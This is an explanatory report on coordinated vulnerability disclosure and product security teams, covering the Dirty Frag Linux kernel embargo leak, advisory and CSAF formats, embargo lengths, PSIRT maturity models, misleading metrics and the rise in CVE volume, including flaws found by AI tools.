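| 11 May | Microsoft reported limited attacks that might involve Dirty Frag or an earlier flaw, Copy Fail |
| 13 May | Cologne told users to keep the three parts disabled even after patching, because of a new variant called Fragnesia |

The outsider, a developer who goes by Trevor, told iTnews that the flaw was visible in a public change to the kernel's code. Trevor had not known about the embargo and said, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". That seems fair, since the embargo covered the explanation of the flaw and the repair was already public. A skilled reader could work out the flaw from the repair without AI, although AI tools probably make such discoveries more common.

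The leak didn't come from the mailing list, so a smaller or more disciplined list wouldn't have prevented it. Telling the distributions earlier might have helped. The network developers had Kim's patches for about a week before the distributions received the details, and the plan then gave the distributions five days to prepare. Notifying them on 30 April would have given them more time, but more people would have known about the flaw for longer. Open-source developers usually discuss repairs in public, so the safest plan is probably to keep the gap between the visible repair and the packaged updates as short as possible.

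After the leak, each distribution had to decide how to respond. AlmaLinux (2026), whose product is based on Red Hat's, backported the available repair for one of the flaws to its own kernels without waiting for Red Hat's patches. The main kernel still had no repair for the other flaw. Customers could disable the affected parts, but iTnews reported that this would stop IPsec, which protects network traffic, and a file-sharing system called AFS. An office that relied on IPsec to connect its branches had to choose between losing that connection and staying exposed.

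### Reading an advisory

FIRST suggests a standard template for advisories with a title, summary, CVE identifiers, affected products and their status, acknowledgements, references and revision history. The template has no separate fields for severity, remedy or workaround, the information most customers want. CISA asks for severity scores and the steps customers should take, so a vendor would benefit from combining the two lists.

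Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) is a useful example because it covers several flaws. The table describes each field of the notice and adds details about the workaround, credit and revisions from the other Dirty Frag notices.

| Field | What the notices contain | What a customer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifiers | Red Hat lists CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500 and CVE-2026-46300 | Find the same flaws in other vendors' notices |
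| Affected products | Red Hat says two of the three flaws affect its products | Check whether there is anything to fix |
| Severity | Red Hat explains that a user with a local account could gain full control | Decide how quickly to act |
| Remedy | Red Hat has released fixes for all affected products | Install the fix and restart |
| Workaround | Cologne recommends disabling esp4, esp6 and rxrpc unless the system needs them | Reduce the risk before a fix arrives |
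| Credit | AlmaLinux links to the researcher's own account | Read the original research |
| Revision history | Cologne dates its changed advice 13 May | See whether earlier precautions are still enough |

The identifiers are especially important here because sources used the nicknames inconsistently. Help Net Security used "Copy Fail 2.0" for CVE-2026-43284, Cologne used "Copy Fail 2" for CVE-2026-43500, and Red Hat reported it as another name for Dirty Frag as a whole. If an administrator asked whether the servers had the fix for Copy Fail 2, a colleague could answer correctly but about a different flaw.

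A severity rating also needs some explanation. Red Hat's description of the attack would give a CVSS version 3.1 base score of 7.8, assuming the attack is simple and gives total control. This is High rather than Critical because the attacker needs an account on the computer. That requirement may be reassuring on a laptop with one user, but it isn't much of an obstacle on a university server with thousands of student accounts.

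The revision history could have changed what administrators did. On 8 May, Help Net Security advised them to reverse the workaround after installing the patch and restarting. Five days later, Cologne advised keeping it in place, because a kernel with the original fix could still be vulnerable to Fragnesia. Anyone who followed the first advice without checking for updates would have removed a protection they still needed. A vendor should therefore put the date and reason for each change near the top of the advisory, and alert subscribers when a change requires action.

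FIRST suggests that vendors can describe less severe flaws in a support article instead of a full advisory, and use the same kind of article to explain why they rejected a report. Release notes should list the CVE identifiers and explain how the new version deals with each flaw. CISA warns against silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it.

CISA also wants advisories on a web page that requires no login or payment. That isn't enough for the doorbell company, since few homeowners read security advisories. A short message in the phone app asking owners to update, with a link to the full advisory, would serve most of them better.

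### Advisories that software can read

A large organisation may receive advisories from dozens of vendors, each using its own layout. Someone has to read each one, find the affected versions and compare them with what the organisation owns. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that lets software do this comparison.

A CSAF file contains much the same information as the web page, but as structured data. One part identifies the document, its publisher and its revisions. Another lists products and versions. The last describes each vulnerability and gives the status of each product, such as affected, fixed, not affected or still under investigation. The doorbell company's file might list software version 4.1 as affected and 4.2 as fixed.

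Suppose a hospital receives 200 advisories a month and an analyst spends ten minutes reading each one, which takes more than 33 hours in total. If software compares the advisories with the hospital's inventory and finds that only 12 concern its equipment, the analyst can read those in two hours and use the time saved to install fixes.

The "not affected" status also saves the vendor work. When a popular free library has a flaw, customers who know that a product contains the library will ask whether they are at risk. If the doorbell never uses the faulty part, the company can say so once in a file instead of answering hundreds of e-mails.

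CSAF works well only if the customer keeps accurate records. If a hospital's inventory lists a device as "front entrance camera" and the vendor's file uses a model number, the software may find no match and miss a real problem. The vendor can also misstate which versions are affected, and customers will then act on the mistake faster. FIRST's PSIRT framework asks vendors only to "consider" a machine-readable format such as CSAF. FIRST's multi-party guidelines say vendors should provide machine-readable advisories, and CISA recommends CSAF outright. The firmer advice seems better for vendors that sell to hospitals or factories, though those that sell only to homeowners have less to gain.

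### How long should a finder wait?

The company would like the student to stay silent until the patch is ready, but she may reasonably want a date when she can publish. Vendors and finders have argued for years over whether to set that date in advance or negotiate it for each case.

FIRST recommends a "reasonable" embargo but no particular number of days. Others have published limits, which mostly govern how long a flaw stays secret rather than how quickly the vendor has to repair it:

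- Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, is the best-known user of a 90-day limit, according to PortSwigger's Daily Swig.
- Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described a 90-day maximum at the large open-source projects whose vulnerability reports he coordinates.
- GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026.
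- CPANSec (2026), the security group for a public library of Perl code, cut its default from 28 days to 14.
- The private list for Linux distributions has a 14-day maximum.

These limits aren't directly comparable because they start at different times. The Linux list counts from the first message to the list, when a patch may already exist. In the Dirty Frag case, that was about a week after Kim's first report. A 90-day limit usually starts when the vendor first learns of the flaw, so it also has to cover diagnosis and repair.

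The main argument for a fixed limit is that it prevents stalling. If every date is negotiable, the doorbell company can always ask for two more weeks, and the student can't tell whether the engineers need them. The PSIRT can also point to a fixed date when a product manager wants to finish a launch first. During any delay, the doorbells' owners are at risk without knowing it. CISA points out that a long embargo doesn't necessarily make them safer, since attackers may discover the flaw on their own.

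GNOME has another reason for a shorter limit. People who aren't regular maintainers sometimes write a fix once a flaw has a CVE identifier, but they can't help while the report is secret, so 90 days of confidentiality may delay the repair in a project with few maintainers. This argument doesn't apply to the doorbell company, whose customers can't see or change its code.

Supporters of negotiated timing reply that flaws differ too much for a single deadline. A missing check in a phone app may take an afternoon to repair, while a flaw in a chip may involve several companies and months of testing. If the deadline passes before a fix is ready, customers learn about the flaw but have no patch to install. FIRST notes that attackers can typically build an attack faster than vendors can develop a remedy and users can install it. A hard deadline may also encourage vendors to release a patch they haven't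 tested properly. GNOME rejected immediate disclosure partly because it would be unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressure to produce an urgent fix.

Openwall's published records from the private Linux list include three embargoes from early 2026, which lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days. The longest involved AppArmor, a security component of Linux. The planned publication date moved from 3 March to 10 March, and the participants then agreed to wait for the patches to appear in the main kernel, even if that slightly exceeded the limit. They published on 12 March.

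Three cases are too few to establish an average, and the figures measure only time on the list, not the full time to fix. Because the list has a maximum, a flaw that needs two months of work can't spend two months there, so repairs may look faster than they are. The cases do show that teams can use nearly all of the time they get, which is some support for having a limit, and that a day's flexibility can prevent publication just before the patches arrive.

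A default disclosure date with a clear way to extend it seems better than either extreme. CPANSec treats its 14 days as a recommendation and gives maintainers more time if they ask. CISA also allows a time frame to be a "negotiated default starting point". The student could offer 90 days and agree to one extension if the company shows her a working patch and a release date. Both sides should also agree to disclose the flaw earlier if burglars start using it.

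If the date arrives and there is still no fix, she can take a middle course between silence and publishing everything. FIRST describes an option in which the finder or vendor names the product and the worst possible result but gives no details that would help an attacker. She could add the workaround and hold back her demonstration. Burglars would learn that a flaw exists, and some might find it, but owners could switch off the settings page in the meantime.

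## How is a team's maturity measured?

The doorbell company has handled one report from the first e-mail to the advisory. It may have succeeded because the team is well organised, or because one good analyst happened to be working that week. A maturity model is a way to tell which. Several organisations publish maturity models, but the models measure different things, so the same team can look advanced on one and fail another.

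### FIRST's three levels

FIRST sorts the services in its framework into three levels. A Level 1 (basic) team can receive a report, check it, get the flaw fixed and tell customers. A Level 2 (intermediate) team still mostly reacts to events but has trained for them. A Level 3 (advanced) team looks for problems before anyone reports them. This table combines FIRST's descriptions with the sample checklist at the back of the document.

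| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational foundations | Executive sponsor, budget, first policies | Charter, organisational model, management support, baseline metrics | Fuller policies; known cost of handling vulnerabilities |
| 1. Stakeholders | A list of who they are | Processes for working with colleagues and customers, including in an emergency | Direct work with finders and industry groups; stakeholder metrics |
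| 2. Discovery | An intake address and encryption key | A list of components in each product; a way to discover unreported flaws | Monitoring of third-party components; a search for variants of each flaw; discovery metrics |
| 3. Triage | Steps for qualifying and analysing reports; a scoring system | Bug bar, safe reproduction, records of repeat finders | Faster handling for proven finders |
| 4. Remediation | A documented fix or mitigation | A formal release plan and repeatable builds | Advanced incident handling; release metrics |
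| 5. Disclosure | A notice to customers, with credit for the finder | A notification system, early coordination with other vendors, vulnerability metrics | A playbook for publishing at the same time as other vendors |
| 6. Training | Nothing listed | Training for PSIRT staff; feedback | Training for developers and everyone else involved |

Suppose someone discovers a flaw in a free software library used in the doorbell. A Level 2 team can search its component list for the library, but a Level 1 team has no such list. A Level 3 team follows the library's announcements and can start work the same day. It also looks for variants of the flaw and agrees on a publication date with other vendors that use the library.

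FIRST then adds a heading, "Beyond 'Level 3'", with one joking line saying that this sounds impossible but isn't. It lists no services for that level, so nobody can tell whether a team has reached it.

FIRST uses "maturity" to mean a profile of the services a team offers. Its maturity levels don't cover capacity (how many cases a team can handle at once) or how well the team "governs, documents, performs and measures" its work. Two teams could therefore both count as offering "intake of vulnerability reporting" even if one answers finders within a day and the other takes a month.

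In the services framework, FIRST suggests measuring maturity, at least for discovery, by both the availability and the efficiency of a team's services. The three levels cover only availability. In 2022, FIRST's group of PSIRT practitioners still listed a "PSIRT capability maturity assessment" among its planned publications, which suggests that its members didn't think the 2019 levels had met that need.

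### One team on the scale

Suppose that two years after the student's report, the doorbell company's PSIRT looks like this:

- It has three full-time analysts, its own budget and a one-sentence mandate signed by a vice-president.
- Its approved policies follow the two ISO standards, but it has no charter.
- It has a public contact page, an encryption key, a case database, and templates for advisories and replies to finders.
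- It pays small bounties but hasn't promised not to sue finders.
- It keeps a component list for every product and gets automatic alerts about flaws in those components.
- It can reproduce attacks on an isolated network, but it has no written bug bar or release plan.
- It counts reports and advisories by severity each month, and it trains nobody outside the team.

The doorbell team has everything on the Level 1 checklist. It also has some Level 2 services, such as reproduction, and the component monitoring that FIRST puts at Level 3. But FIRST expects a team to establish each level before moving up, and tells teams aiming for Level 3 to go back and fix any weak foundations. On that reading, the team is still at Level 1 because it lacks a charter and a release plan. A strict assessor could question even Level 1, because FIRST stresses in the main text that a team needs a clear charter from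 the start.

Discovery is also ambiguous because the services framework and the checklist define "new" vulnerabilities differently. In the framework, new vulnerabilities are those the company finds through its own testing, while "unreported" ones are those outsiders have revealed without telling the vendor. The checklist puts unreported vulnerabilities at Level 2 and new ones at Level 3, but it explains "new" as monitoring feeds, forums and outside websites. If the doorbell team starts watching conference programmes, it gains a Level 2 service by the framework's definition and a Level 3 service by the checklist's. In the main text, FIRST also expects a Level 2 team to find vulnerabilities itself, which doesn't fit well with calling that level "reactive".

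The order of the metrics is also odd. FIRST suggests that new teams set an agreed repair time, but its checklist leaves release metrics, including the share of fixes delivered on time, until Level 3. A company could therefore set a deadline in its first year and not check for several years whether engineers met it.

The doorbell team would do better to report a level for each service area, because a customer would learn more from "advanced at monitoring components, no training for developers" than from "Level 1" or "Level 2".

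### SIM3

The Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) covers much of what FIRST's levels leave out. Don Stikvoort wrote it mainly for CSIRTs, which have used it since 2008. Caleff (2019), in *SIM3 Training*, counts 44 parameters: ten for organisation, seven for people, ten for tools and 17 for processes. The 2023 version adds one for dealing with the media. An assessor gives each parameter a level from 0 to 4. For holiday cover, the levels might look like this:

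- **0:** Nobody has thought about it.
- **1:** The analysts know who covers for whom, but nobody has written it down.
- **2:** There is a rota on the team's internal website.
- **3:** The head of the team has formally approved the rota.
- **4:** Someone above the head of the team regularly checks that the arrangement works and discusses the results with the team.

For level 4, Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj (2023), in *SIM3 v2 interim*, recommend a check at least every two years.

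FIRST has used SIM3 to vet applicants since November 2021. It requires a minimum level on 11 parameters and publishes a version of the list for PSIRTs (FIRST, 2023). The last column shows how the doorbell team might score.

| Parameter | Minimum | Doorbell team |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from senior management | 3 | 3: the vice-president has signed it |
| Whom the team serves | 3 | 2: an unapproved page lists the products and customers |
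| Authority | 3 | 1: people assume the team can call in engineers |
| Responsibility | 3 | 3: approved policies set out its duties |
| Description of services | 3 | 3: the company has published one |
| Framework document that ties these together | 3 | 1: the team knows it needs a charter |
| Code of conduct | 2 | 2: written but not approved |
| Cover for absences, with at least three members | 2 | 2: three analysts and a written rota |
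| Contact with other teams | 2 | 1: analysts go to meetings when someone invites them |
| Escalation to senior management | 3 | 1: everyone knows to call the vice-president |
| Secure handling of information | 2 | 2: written but not approved |

The team meets six of the 11 minimums. A two-page charter, approved by the vice-president, could raise four of the other five to level 3 by stating whom the team serves, what it has the authority to order and how it escalates a dispute. The fifth needs only a written plan for keeping in touch with other PSIRTs. The team could probably do all this in two weeks without getting any faster at fixing its doorbells. The charter might still help months later, when a product manager refuses to delay a launch.

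Stikvoort and colleagues warn against giving a team much more responsibility than authority, because it then has to do things it has no power to do. This is a common problem for PSIRTs, which answer to finders and customers for repairs that other departments make. A SIM3 assessment can show that nobody has written down the team's authority, but a level 3 rating doesn't mean the authority is sufficient. A charter under which the PSIRT "may advise product teams" would earn the same level as one that lets it stop a release.

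A team can also have a formally approved policy and still provide poor service. *SIM3* (Stikvoort, 2015) gives the example of an approved policy that promises a reaction within a month, which would reach level 3 even though Stikvoort calls it "useless and immature". SIM3 therefore sets minimum requirements for some parameters, such as a human reply to other response teams within two working days. But the parameter for response times isn't among the 11 that FIRST requires, so a slow policy wouldn't by itself keep a team out of FIRST.

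Stikvoort also rejects a single average across all four groups as misleading. The doorbell team's 11 levels average 1.9, which doesn't show the missing authority. Averages within one group are acceptable when presenting to managers, provided the presenter explains what they leave out.

SIM3 only partly fits PSIRTs. An assessor using the full list would ask about spam filters and virus scanners, but no parameter covers component lists or patch testing. FIRST acknowledges that PSIRTs fall somewhat outside the model and asks reviewers to be flexible. Stikvoort and colleagues called the 2023 version "interim" and planned additions in 2024 for teams other than CSIRTs.

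Teams can use SIM3 and FIRST's services framework together. One SIM3 parameter covers whether a team has described its services, but the team decides which services to offer and can choose them from the framework. FIRST's membership form lists all 28 PSIRT services, and applicants mark the ones they offer.

Other organisations use SIM3 with different minimums. Dufkova, Stikvoort and colleagues used it to build a three-step maturity path for European CSIRTs. *SIM3 & Mature Teams* (Kossakowski, Maj and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such paths for growth from the single threshold that FIRST sets for entry. A team's statement that it uses SIM3 is therefore weak evidence of its maturity unless the team also gives its levels and the minimums it meets.

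### The Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model

HackerOne released its Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model in September 2015 for organisations preparing to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders. It presented the model as a free, practical resource for improving how these organisations respond to reports. Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, later founded Luta Security, which now publishes the model. She also co-edited the two ISO standards on vulnerabilities, which the model refers to repeatedly.

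Luta Security's *Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model* (2020) has five areas with three levels each:

| Area | Basic | Advanced | Expert | Doorbell team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Executive support | Policies that follow the ISO standards or similar | Support, processes, budget and dedicated staff | Expert |
| Engineering | A way to receive reports, and a bug database | Separate tracking of security bugs, with records of decisions and postponed fixes | Analysis of root causes to eliminate whole classes of flaw | Basic |
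| Communications | A way to receive reports and a trustworthy channel for advisories | Repeatable messages for finders, partners, customers and the media | Organised sharing of information with partners before release | Basic |
| Analytics | Number and severity of flaws over time | Root causes fed back to developers | Live evidence of attacks used to change repair plans | Basic |
| Incentives | Thanks or small gifts, and a promise of no legal action | Bounties or special rewards | Rewards designed to disrupt the market for vulnerabilities | Unclear |

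The doorbell team rates Expert for organisation on this scale, even though it falls short on five of FIRST's membership requirements, which are based on SIM3. This scale gives a lot of weight to the team's budget and three dedicated analysts, while SIM3 gives more weight to written authority. Under incentives, the team's bug bounty would fit the Advanced level, but the team doesn't meet even Basic because it hasn't promised not to sue people who find vulnerabilities.

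The models also differ on staffing. FIRST counts some dedicated staff among the essentials for a new team. SIM3's minimum of three members can include part-timers, and Luta Security doesn't mention dedicated staff until its Expert level. FIRST's advice seems better for a company with several products on sale, since a PSIRT whose members all have other jobs may have nobody free when a serious report arrives. Luta Security is better on legal threats, because it includes a promise of no legal action at its lowest level, while FIRST's services for dealing with finders don't include one.

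Threatpost's *Model Assesses Readiness to Accept Outside Vulnerability Reports* described the original version as a five-minute survey. A manager could use the survey to start a discussion about what the company lacks, but customers shouldn't rely on the result.

### IEC 62443-4-1

IEC 62443-4-1 is an international standard for the secure development of industrial control products, such as the controllers that run pumps. One of its eight practices covers defect handling and requires manufacturers to have processes for receiving reports, reviewing them, assessing their impact, dealing with the flaws, disclosing them and periodically reviewing the process itself. The standard has four maturity levels, from improvised work to continuous improvement. A manufacturer can reach the second level with a written procedure, but the third requires evidence that staff follow it repeatedly.

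An outside body can certify a manufacturer's development process against the standard. The doorbell maker's PSIRT couldn't earn certification alone, because the standard also covers design, coding and testing. If the company sold entry systems to factories and applied for certification, the PSIRT's case records would be good evidence for intake and disclosure. On defect handling, it would probably fall short on the periodic review, which it has never done. Without a bug bar, it would also have trouble showing that its assessments are consistent.

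CIP, an open-source project that maintains Linux for industrial systems, did testing under the same family of standards and published the results of several security tools alongside its own analysis. Some tools had flagged problems only because files weren't in the usual places. When CIP asked an outside assessor, BV, about any critical issues, BV raised none and recommended installing all available updates. An assessor who sees test results like these has better evidence than one who sees only an approved policy, but a certificate for a good process doesn't guarantee that the next flaw will be fixed quickly.

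### What the metrics count

Maturity levels describe how a team works, while metrics can show its results. The FIRST framework includes metrics in four services (1.7 for stakeholders, 2.5 for discovery, 4.4 for releases and 5.4 for disclosure), and any of these metrics can mislead.

| Measure | Service | Intended use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received and flaws confirmed | 2.5, 4.4 | Planning staff | Few confirmed flaws can mean poor reports or too strict a bug bar |
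| Flaws by component and type of weakness | 2.5, 4.4 | Finding risky components and training needs | A component that many people examine looks worse than one nobody examines |
| Reports by source | 2.5 | Seeing how well known the PSIRT is | Many outside reports can also mean that the company's own testers miss a lot |
| First responses on time | 2.5 | Checking that finders get a prompt answer | An automatic reply may count |
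| Downtime of reporting channels | 2.5 | Checking that finders can reach the team | A mailbox can work while nobody reads it |
| Time to triage | 2.5 | Judging performance and workload | Rejecting difficult reports shortens it |
| Flaws exploited, fully disclosed or found through the media | 2.5 | Judging the risk to products | The team counts only the cases it notices |
| Assessments, fix plans and fixes on time | 4.4 | Holding product teams to deadlines | A fix one day late counts the same as one six months late |
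| Number of incidents | 4.4 | Judging the risk to the company | A narrower definition of "incident" lowers it |
| Advisories and CVE entries | 5.4 | Planning staff; becoming a CVE numbering authority | A vendor that fixes flaws silently has fewer |
| Views of advisory pages | 5.4 | Deciding whether to alert customers directly | Customers whose software reads the advisories may never open the page |
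| Costs, quality and other measures stakeholders request | 1.7 | Answering each group's concerns | Customers who don't know about a flaw have no reason to complain |

A ticketing system can also count closed cases, a measure FIRST doesn't list. Suppose one analyst closes ten cases in a week by rejecting reports with a standard letter, while another closes one after spending the week reproducing the student's attack. If the company ranks analysts by closed cases, it rewards them for rejecting reports they haven't understood. The team could instead count rejected, fixed and duplicate cases separately, and record how often a second analyst overturns a rejection.

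On-time rates can rank product teams in the wrong order. For example, a company might promise to fix High-severity flaws within 30 days. If its doorbell team fixes eight flaws on day 30 and two on day 200, its on-time rate is 80%. If its camera team fixes ten flaws, all on day 35, its rate is 0%. Yet the doorbell flaws were open for a total of 640 days, compared with 350 for the camera flaws. Managers should therefore look at how late the late fixes were, as well as how many fixes were late.

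A team's on-time rate also depends on which flaws it counts. Suppose 20 flaws have passed their deadline, and engineers fixed 12 on time but haven't fixed the other eight. The on-time rate is 100% if the team counts only completed fixes, but 60% if it counts every flaw that was due. The 100% figure is misleading because it leaves out the flaws that most need attention.

FIRST's release metrics stop when the company delivers a fix, but the doorbells stay vulnerable until their owners install it. A patch released in 20 days does little good if 70% of older doorbells still lack it six months later. A company whose products report their software version could easily measure how many have installed the patch. FIRST also says stakeholders may ask about quality, but defines no measure of it. The doorbell company could count the fixes it had to replace because the attack still worked or the update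 broke something else.

*Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Moussouris, 2021) proposes detailed duplicate rates as an indicator of code quality and of maturity in handling vulnerabilities. If five finders report the doorbell's password flaw in four months, the flaw is probably easy to find and the company has probably been slow to fix it. But a popular doorbell will attract more duplicates than an obscure one, so the rate is more useful for following one product over time than for comparing companies.

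FIRST sensibly addresses some of these problems by telling teams to ask each group of stakeholders what it needs to know, and to explain the figures rather than just send them. If reports double after the company launches a bounty, for example, executives might conclude that the doorbells have become less secure. A sentence about the bounty could prevent that mistake. FIRST also recommends keeping old data to spot trends, but comparisons over time will be unreliable if the company has changed its bug bar. The team should mark such changes on every chart.

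### Who does the rating?

A team can rate itself quickly and cheaply. Its members know things an outside assessor wouldn't discover in a day, such as which policies everyone ignores. But they may have grown used to a problem, and the person who fills in the form is often rating their own work.

Stikvoort and colleagues suggest checking unwritten practices by asking several team members to explain the same one. If the doorbell company's three analysts give different accounts of how to escalate a dispute, the team has learned that they don't share an understanding of the practice, which a tick on a form would have hidden.

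FIRST's membership process adds review by other teams. The candidate finds two existing members to sponsor it, then completes a SIM3 self-assessment. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation. That sponsor reviews the assessment, visits the team in person or by video, and writes a report. Both sponsors also write letters of support. FIRST's staff, membership committee and board then consider the application, and other members can object. FIRST estimates that the whole process takes about seven months, including one day for the visit.

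A sponsor who runs another PSIRT can ask better questions than a general auditor. Sponsors also have reason to be careful, because a team they recommend will receive confidential information from other members. But FIRST encourages candidates to approach teams they have already worked with, and a sponsor may not want to embarrass a colleague. Members must update their contact and team details every year, but the published process sets no date for a second site visit. To a customer, membership is therefore evidence that the team once met 11 minimum requirements, possibly years ago.

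Independent assessment reduces the risk of bias from friendly reviewers. Kossakowski and colleagues define a third-party assessor as one with no stake in the organisation under review. Trusted Introducer, a European scheme for response teams, certifies teams against SIM3 and requires them to renew every three years. As of March 2015, Stikvoort listed only 12 certified teams, although more than 100 European CSIRTs supported the model. The Open CSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI “Accredited” Status* (2025) presents certification as a way to show improvement to those who depend on a team.

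None of these methods requires an assessor to ask finders how the team treated them. Finders' answers would be a good check on the team's own account, since they know how long the first reply took and whether the updates stopped. HackerOne moved in this direction in 2025, when it collected feedback from an advisory board of security researchers for a newer framework for bug bounty programmes.

An outsider can also check a few things without the vendor's permission, such as whether the contact page works and whether past advisories show when the vendor received the report. ENISA found that PSIRTs don't describe their services in a standard form, which makes it harder to compare vendors this way.

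### Do more mature teams fix flaws faster?

No published study appears to rate a group of PSIRTs on any of these models and then compare how quickly or how well their companies fix flaws. FIRST bases its levels on lessons from many organisations, but gives no repair times for teams at each level. Stikvoort and colleagues report that SIM3's simplicity has proved worth its drawbacks since 2008, a judgement about the model's ease of use. ENISA's survey of seven PSIRTs was not designed to show whether higher-rated teams fix flaws faster or better, and was too small to do so.

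Moussouris makes a related claim that several years of data show poorly designed disclosure and bounty programmes are inefficient at reducing risk. The slides don't compare repair times at Basic, Advanced and Expert organisations, so they don't show that moving up the model would help. Moussouris runs a company that advises organisations on these programmes, and much of the other writing on maturity comes from people who designed the models or train others to use them. They know the subject well but aren't neutral judges of whether the models work.

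FIRST describes a Level 3 team as an advanced team that delivers updates consistently, keeps pace with incoming work and has customers who are "(generally) happy". If researchers used this description to choose mature teams, they would find that those teams perform well because they had selected them for performing well. To avoid this circularity, they would need to rate teams by services or documents alone and measure the results separately.

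Simply comparing teams' maturity with their repair times could still mislead. Large vendors can afford both better documentation and more engineers, so a link between maturity and fast repairs might only reflect bigger budgets. A team that already works quickly may also have more time to write policies. However, mature teams probably record dates more carefully and accept difficult cases that weaker teams reject, so their average repair time could look worse even if their customers were safer.

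Some parts of maturity, such as a component list or an on-call rota, could plausibly speed up repairs directly. The case that a code of conduct or a statistics process does so is much weaker. A total score combines both kinds. Until better evidence exists, a small team should start with changes that remove delays it has seen.

FIRST could help test the rest, because it knows when each PSIRT applied and which parameters the team had to improve to join. Researchers could compare repair times for flaws of similar severity in the two years before and after each team joined, using vendors that joined later as a control group. A clear drop in repair times after teams obtained written authority would be much better evidence for maturity models than anything their designers have published.

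## Can a team keep up when reports outnumber its people?

A team can offer every service in the FIRST framework and still fall behind. Whether it keeps up depends on how many reports arrive, how many of them are valid, and how long valid and invalid reports each take to handle.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a PSIRT receives 100 reports a month, of which 20 are valid. A valid report takes 12 hours of work and an invalid one takes two. The month's work is then:

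20 × 12 + 80 × 2 = 400 hours

The company has hired just enough people for that. Then reports double to 200 a month, but still only 20 are valid. The valid reports still take 240 hours, but the 180 invalid ones take 360. The total is 600 hours a month, 200 more than the team can work. After six months the backlog is 1,200 hours, so if the team takes reports in order of arrival, a new one waits three months before anyone opens it. A finder who agreed to wait 90 days before publishing could publish at about the time an analyst first reads the report.

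For N reports, of which V are valid, the work comes to 2N + 10V hours. Every report costs two hours, and every valid one costs ten more. This means that better reports create more work:

| Reports | Valid | Hours on valid reports | Hours on invalid reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| 200 | 20 | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| 200 | 40 | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| 100 | 60 | 720 | 80 | 800 |

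A team that receives 200 reports, 20 of them valid, spends 60% of its time on the invalid ones, so it needs a quicker way to reject them. If a team receives 100 reports and 60 are valid, it spends 90% of its time on real flaws and needs more engineers, because better filtering would save it little time.

### How much did volume grow in 2026?

The number of published CVE entries grew much faster than forecasters expected. In June, FIRST raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 in its press release and about 68,000 in a blog post of the same date. The lower figure is probably the original, and FIRST seems to have raised the blog's figure later without updating the release. Gamblin (2026) had projected 65,632 in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) still gave roughly 66,000 when it summarised the blog post two weeks later.

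Both figures were soon out of date. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries by late September and that experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. That forecast is about twice the 48,185 that Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives for 2025.

FIRST also reported that disclosures were 46% above its February projections, which makes the February forecast look worse than it was. Gamblin measured the 46% against monthly figures that add up to 43,757 for the year. But FIRST's published February median was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The June figure of 66,000 is only 11% above that median, and even 96,000 is inside the interval.

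CVE counts are a poor guide to a PSIRT's workload. They leave out every report that a vendor rejected, and they include old flaws that have only now received a number. Gamblin found that GitHub published 4,313 CVE entries from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was numbering flaws already listed in its own database. That increase made up more than half of all growth over the previous year. At that point, AI-discovered flaws were less than 1% of the total.

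Cataloguing probably explains less of the high count over the summer. Gamblin's model projected 5,499 entries for August, assuming publication habits stayed the same, but Google counted 10,740. Google's January count was only 18% higher than Gamblin's, so differences in method can't explain most of the August gap.

Some vendors saw much steeper growth than the total. *The First CVE Wave* (2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck that show increases by mid-May of 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware and 157% for Mozilla. These percentages partly reflect small starting numbers, since Gamblin counted only 52 Chrome entries in the first four months of 2025. Anthropic's models found 22 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model found 271 of those fixed in Firefox 150. At 12 hours each, 271 valid reports would take the invented team 3,252 hours, or about eight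 months of its time.

### Are AI-found flaws worth the team's time?

Flaws found by AI seem to be at least as serious as other flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI had probably discovered with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws Medium Risk and 39% Low Risk, compared with 28% Medium and 69% Low for the others.

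That leaves about 3% above Medium in both groups, so the most dangerous flaws didn't make up a larger share of what AI found. Google also thinks the difference largely reflects where people use the tools, since research programmes often assign AI agents to sensitive systems. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number.

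Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. APNIC reports that FIRST's forecasters advise customers to expand their security programmes in line with the amount of software they run, not the number of CVE entries, but expect more work for developers and PSIRTs. A hospital can postpone fixing a published flaw that nobody is likely to attack, but a PSIRT can't tell whether a private report describes a flaw that attackers will exploit until somebody has read it.

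Attackers can also exploit the rare serious flaw quickly. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of publication. Five more groups followed within a week.

The share of valid reports seems to be rising as well. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that open-source maintainers used to receive mostly worthless reports from AI models and now receive good ones. It cites the CyberGym benchmark, on which models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such models. The benchmark also doesn't measure the share of reports that are valid, since a model could find most of the real flaws and still report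 many imaginary ones. But if Anthropic is right about the trend, teams that prepare only for bad reports will be unprepared for the valid ones, which take more work to handle.

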